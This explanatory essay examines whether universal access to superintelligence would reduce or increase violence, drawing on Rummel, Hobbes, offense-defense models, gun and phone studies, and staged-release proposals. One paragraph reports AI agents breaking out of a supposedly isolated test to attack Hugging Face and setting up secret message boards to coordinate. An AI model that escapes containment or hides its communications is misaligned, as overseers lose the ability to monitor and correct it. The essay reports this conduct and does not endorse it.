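Naam is right that concentrated power has a terrible record. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments killed about 169 million people outside battle from 1900 to 1987, through means such as massacres, labour camps and deliberate famines. That was more than four times the number who died in combat. He later raised his figure for the whole century to 262 million, mainly because he added the famine under Mao and many more deaths under colonial rule.

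Many historians think Rummel's figures are much too high. He collected published estimates, good and bad, and chose a number between the lowest and the highest, so a few wild guesses could raise his total. When Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for Tito's Yugoslavia in 2004, he found that they came from unreliable sources and were badly exaggerated. Rummel estimated that the Soviet government killed about 62 million people. The historian Timothy Snyder, using archives opened after the Soviet collapse, thinks Stalin's government deliberately killed about 6 million civilians, or 9 million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps. Rummel's estimate covers a longer period, but that explains only a little of the difference.

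Even so, governments have almost certainly killed more people than private murderers have. Nobody knows the world's homicide rate in the early twentieth century. If the rate from 1900 to 1987 was about 7 per 100,000 people a year, roughly what it was in 2000, murderers killed some 16 million people in that period. Even if Rummel's total for the same years is three times too high, governments killed about 56 million.

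But governments also prevent killing. Rummel's original total works out at about 70 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Pinker's estimate for war in societies without a state is about 500. Many anthropologists think that is also too high, but it would have to be several times too high for governments to look like the greater danger. Rummel blamed power that nobody could check, and didn't want to abolish governments. He found that democracies killed far fewer of their own citizens than dictatorships did. His figures are a good argument for limiting what rulers can do, but they aren't evidence about whether giving everyone superintelligence would limit them.

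AI could weaken one of the oldest limits on rulers, which is that they need other people to kill for them. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup it was meant to support collapsed. Machines might not refuse such an order. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Mounk and Ball, a former White House adviser, discuss a 2026 dispute over such machines. Anthropic would not drop contract terms that barred the US Department of War from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that choose and kill targets with no human involved. The department then declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies under foreign control.

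Whoever was right, the resistance came from a company that had something the government wanted. Millions of people had access to Claude, but that gave them no say in the contract. A personal superintelligence would help citizens expose such a plan and organise against it. But they would also need the physical means to stop armed drones, and a government that planned to use drones against them would be unlikely to let them acquire those means.

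### Hobbes on equality

Thomas Hobbes thought that equal power would make people more violent. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people are roughly equal in the way that matters most and that nobody is strong enough to feel safe, because even the weakest man can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining forces with others.

Hobbes thought that without a government over everyone, this equality led to violence in two ways. People who want the same thing each have a fair hope of getting it, so they are more willing to fight for it. They also fear each other, and striking first may be the best protection. This is true even for a man content with what he has, because if he only defends himself, more ambitious neighbours may conquer others until they are too strong for him. Hobbes added that people also fight over their reputations, sometimes because of a word or a smile.

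Fear can lead peaceful people to attack. Suppose that peace with your neighbour is worth 10 to you, attacking him first is worth 6, and being attacked first is worth nothing. If you think the chance that he will attack is q, waiting is worth 10(1 − q) on average, so attacking is better if q is above 40 per cent. He is making the same calculation about you, so anything that makes him more afraid of you gives you more reason to be afraid of him.

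Good defences can stop this. If you would still have 5 left after he attacked, waiting would be worth 10 − 5q, and you would attack only if q were above 80 per cent. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines for this reason, since the submarines would survive a surprise attack and could then retaliate. No two countries with nuclear weapons have fought a full-scale war against each other, which is one of the better arguments for a balance of power.

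Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and each watches the others closely. Giving everyone superintelligence would create a balance among billions of people, including the few who would not mind dying. It would also make Hobbes's claim that even the weakest person can kill the strongest truer than it was in his day. Most people today have little hope of killing a well-guarded president, but a superintelligence might find a way.

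Shapira put a similar objection to Craig Kaplan, an AI researcher who owns the web address superintelligence.com. In *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*, Kaplan proposes giving millions of people a personal superintelligence and linking them in networks where the AIs check each other. He believes the personal AIs alone would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to below 1 per cent. He and Shapira argued over whether easy-going AIs, which they called "stoners", could survive alongside a "Caesar", an AI that wanted to conquer everything.

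Peaceful people can outnumber a conqueror by a million to one and still lose if they don't notice him in time, or if each waits for somebody else to act. They would do better if their AI assistants could detect the danger and organise a joint defence within minutes. But an assistant that was always ready to join an alliance against a suspected aggressor could frighten innocent people into arming themselves.

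### Lawyers need courts

Hobbes's remedy was a government powerful enough to keep everybody in awe. The lawyers in Zuckerberg's example also depend on such a government, because having equally good lawyers doesn't stop two people from hurting each other. A judge decides who is right, and the loser obeys because officials will otherwise seize his property or imprison him.

In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to protect the Cherokee. Six years later the army drove them from their homes, and thousands died. A superintelligent lawyer could not have done more for the Cherokee in court, because they had already won.

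Where courts work, good lawyers on both sides could reduce violence a little. Two superintelligent lawyers who had seen the same evidence would probably predict the same verdict, so their clients could settle quickly and cheaply. People who can get justice from a court also have less reason to take revenge, as Eisner suggests happened in early modern Europe. But in a country where judges take bribes or militias ignore their rulings, better lawyers would change much less.

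Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt make a related point about Meta's past in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended a scheme to give people in poor countries subsidised access to Facebook, saying that everyone deserved such tools. United Nations investigators later found that Facebook had helped spread hate speech in Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims out of the country in 2017. Trajano and Luyt blame rapid expansion without enough moderation rather than the subsidy.

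Equal access to a new tool can leave people as unequal as before if something else decides the outcome. The Rohingya could use Facebook just as the soldiers could, but only the soldiers had an army. Posts that spread hatred helped prepare the public for the expulsions, and Rohingya villagers could not stop the soldiers by posting.

The Lowy Institute article also doubts that spreading AI through a company spreads power. Meta would give its users new abilities, but their dependence on it would also make the company more important. People in countries with unreliable electricity, few data centres or languages that the models handle badly would also get less out of the same service. Zuckerberg says that no one person should decide how to release superintelligence, and he has given Meta's independent directors the job of approving its safety criteria. But he controls the company, as he acknowledges,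 and that limits how far its board can check him.

### Attackers who stay hidden

People can deter an attacker only if they would know whom to punish. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI spent years investigating the scientist Steven Hatfill, who had nothing to do with them. The bureau took almost seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins, who killed himself before he could be tried. If the victims had been able to retaliate at once with weapons of their own, they might well have hurt the wrong man.

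Superintelligence would help detectives as well as criminals, and it could make it much harder to stay anonymous. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. The private mode he plans for Meta's agents would leave the company with little to tell the police. He may still be right to want both, because a government that could read every conversation would be very hard to resist.

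Zuckerberg is also relaxed about biological weapons. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because it isn't profitable, and he would change course if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for examples is sensible for a danger like fraud, where a company can learn from the first few hundred cases and make the next ones harder, but it doesn't work if the first example is a pandemic. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, makes this objection, pointing out that Zuckerberg never explains how his plan would deal with a disaster that leaves no chance to try again.

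The column's title comes from the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which one family keeps a brutal peace while it alone has dragons. When the family splits and both sides have them, a civil war follows. The column notes that nobody in the series suggests making the kingdom safer by giving everyone a dragon. The story is fiction and proves nothing, but it illustrates Hobbes's worry well. It also illustrates Naam's, because life was miserable when one family had all the dragons.

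A balance of power among people also depends on their AI assistants doing what they ask. Platformer mentions OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face from inside a test that should have been isolated, and set up secret message boards to coordinate. If agents pursue their own aims, a balance between them might not protect anyone. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. He thinks a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path".

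### When more effort favours defence

Whether universal access favours attackers or defenders may depend on how much access everyone has. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who study the effects of AI on international security, modelled land invasions and hacking in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). Their models suggest that when both sides put more effort into what they already do, this helps attackers at first and defenders later.

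Land invasions are the simplest example. If two countries have a handful of soldiers each, neither can invade the other. If both have medium-sized armies, an attacker can gather its troops in one place and go through a gap that the defender doesn't have enough troops to guard. If both have enormous armies, the defender can guard the whole border.

For hacking, suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders search for them separately. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use only those that they have found and the defenders have missed. If each side finds any given flaw with probability x, the average number that attackers can use is

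100x(1 − x).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 |

When both sides improve from finding 10 per cent of the flaws to finding half, attackers have almost three times as many to use. Further improvement helps defenders. If superintelligence let everyone find practically every flaw, hacking of this sort would nearly disappear, much as Zuckerberg predicts. Naam also thinks defence will win in the long run, but he expects break-ins to get worse first because attackers adopt new tools faster.

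In this example, that delay lets attackers use 45 of the 100 flaws if they have found 90 per cent while defenders have found only half. Defenders also need to be very thorough, since one flaw may be enough to break in. Even when both sides find 99 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one usable flaw remains. Companies also keep writing new software with new flaws.

Zuckerberg supports his prediction with the history of open-source software, which anyone can inspect and improve. He says it has proved more secure because more people look for its flaws. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, open AI models will probably share some of this advantage but not all of it, partly because the two technologies differ and outsiders can see less of how a supposedly open model works. A programmer who finds a mistake in open-source code can usually see the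 faulty line and correct it. A model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can just read through them to find the one that makes it help someone poison people. People who have already downloaded the model can also ignore any later correction.

Most violence is harder to defend against than hacking. A company can repair software on a billion computers overnight, but there is no comparably fast way to protect a billion people from physical harm. Even if a superintelligence designed a vaccine on the day a new disease appeared, factories would have to make it and people would have to agree to take it. Extra intelligence might eventually give defenders the advantage, for example through better air filters and early detection of new diseases, but equipping every building would take years. It may also be impossible to protect a person in a crowd from a man with a knife.

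### Guns and mobile phones

American states have come close to testing the balance-of-power argument with handguns. Since the 1980s, most states have passed right-to-carry laws, which allow nearly any adult without a serious criminal record to carry a hidden gun in public. If armed victims deter attackers, these laws should reduce violence, because a robber can't tell who has a gun.

Using data from American counties between 1977 and 1992, the economists John Lott and David Mustard estimated in 1997 that laws letting people carry concealed handguns had reduced murder by about 8 per cent, aggravated assault by 7 per cent and rape by 5 per cent. But many of the states that passed these laws early were fairly rural and escaped the worst of the crack cocaine epidemic. Crime may have risen faster in other states because of crack rather than because they restricted guns. In 2004 a National Research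 Council panel concluded that the evidence was not enough to determine whether the laws increased or reduced crime.

Later research has mostly contradicted Lott and Mustard. In 2019 John Donohue, Abhay Aneja and Kyle Weber compared each state that had passed a right-to-carry law with a weighted average of states that had not, chosen to closely match that state's earlier crime rates. Ten years after the laws took effect, violent crime was 13 to 15 per cent higher than in the matched average. RAND, a research organisation that reviews American studies of gun policy, now gives its highest rating to the evidence that these laws increase gun homicides.

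Most people who carry guns legally never shoot anyone, so right-to-carry laws may have done much of their harm indirectly. Donohue and colleagues found that in large cities, thieves stole more guns after the laws passed and police solved a smaller share of violent crimes. Something similar could happen with AI if criminals stole accounts or copied models from law-abiding owners. Guns are a harsh test of the argument, though, because a gun can threaten an attacker but can't stop his bullet, while a superintelligence could help people protect themselves without threatening anybody.

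Mobile phones are closer to AI in that people can use them to organise an attack or to call for help. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach (2013) divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and found that organised violence was more common in places with phone coverage, even after allowing for differences such as population and wealth. They think phones made it easier for armed groups to recruit and coordinate. In Iraq, however, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann (2015) found that insurgents made fewer attacks in an area after it gained phone coverage during the war.

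Part of the contrast may come from how researchers learned about the violence. The African study relied largely on news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear of an attack if witnesses have phones. In 2016, Weidmann compared news reports with military records from Afghanistan and showed that this reporting bias can make phones look more dangerous than they are. The Iraqi study used American military records, which should have less of this bias.

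Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that phones reduced violence in Iraq because people could report insurgents without being seen talking to soldiers, and because the authorities could listen in on insurgents' calls. If so, phones helped because people could call someone who was able and willing to act. In parts of Africa where the police were far away or dangerous themselves, a phone would have helped a rebel commander more than a villager. Neither study tested this explanation for the difference between their results, but it fits what happened to the Cherokee.

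### One agent each or one for everyone

People could also be worse off if each had their own agent, even when nobody intends harm. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) tested this in four simulated settings where users shared resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served them all.

Suppose ten villages fish in the same lake. An extra boat earns 10 for the village that sends it but reduces every village's catch, including its own, by 2. An agent that serves one village will send the boat, because its village gains 8 overall. If all ten agents do this, each village gains 10 from its own boat but loses 20 from the ten boats together, leaving it 10 worse off. An agent that served all ten villages would send no extra boats. Greater intelligence alone would not prevent this problem, although smarter agents might be quicker to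 negotiate a limit and monitor it.

These simulations were about sharing resources, and nobody in them attacked anyone. But quarrels over water, grazing and fish sometimes turn violent, so agents that each pushed hard for their own user might cause fights that a shared agent would prevent. Whoever controlled the shared agent, though, would have the concentrated power that Naam and Zuckerberg fear, and a community that disagreed with the agent's decisions would have no agent of its own to argue its case. Ten villages might reasonably share an agent for the lake and keep separate ones for everything else.

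### Between one owner and everyone

A similar compromise for superintelligence as a whole would be for several competing companies to offer it as a service without releasing the weights. Each company could still ban users who planned attacks, and customers could leave a company that abused its power. Naam says that competition between such companies is already far less risky than one laboratory's monopoly, though he would also like open-weight models and would like people to use different companies' AIs to check each other. But a government might control all the companies at once, which is harder to do with models that people run at home.

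Companies could also give everyone most abilities but withhold the most dangerous ones. A tutor, lawyer or adviser doesn't need to help anyone make viruses more infectious, so nearly all the supposed moral benefits of mass access would remain. Zuckerberg warns that restrictions lead towards centralisation, and that people need hacking skills to repair the huge number of minor systems no expert will ever look at. Ben Brooks argues in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* that restrictions should be a last resort and need confident evidence. That is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, but if the danger is a pandemic, confident evidence may arrive too late. Withholding is easier to defend in biology than in hacking, because millions of people have computers to protect while very few have any use for a more infectious virus.

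Defenders could get new abilities before everyone else. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected cyber defenders first, and Anthropic did something similar with its Mythos model, according to Platformer. OpenAI's essay *The Silent Consensus* describes advanced AI systems finding serious flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure. The people who disclosed these flaws wanted them repaired before attackers could exploit them. In the earlier example, a head start would let defenders find most of the 100 flaws while attackers had found few.

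Zuckerberg proposes that companies offer the government a head start by giving it unfinished versions of new models during training, along with engineers, so that it can protect critical systems without delaying the public release. But a head start gives power to whoever receives it, and a government could use the same models to break into its critics' computers. Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank surely would, but a village clinic or an opposition newspaper might not, even though attackers want to get into their computers too.

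A more ambitious plan is to keep everyone's power balanced while AI improves. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) suggests first giving everyone an assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. The leading company would then make a model only slightly better, so that it could not defeat all the existing ones combined, and give it to everyone before starting on the next. If the company kept a new model for itself, it would risk a conflict it couldn't win against the rest of the world.

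Whether people could hold each other in check depends heavily on how much AI improves at each step. Zuckerberg says a self-improving AI might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. If power depended only on computing capacity multiplied by efficiency, the owner of such a system could outweigh everyone else combined with just under 1 per cent of the world's computing capacity. Zuckerberg wants most computing power to keep working for ordinary people, and he hopes several companies would reach this point at about the same time, but a lead of a few months might be enough for one company to outweigh the rest.

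Dickens gives the gradual plan perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of preventing the leading company from keeping its best model. He doubts that it would help if attacking is easier than defending. The plan would also require an international agreement to slow AI down, inspections, and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who cheated. If countries could agree on all that, he argues, they could agree to stop building superintelligence, which he would prefer.
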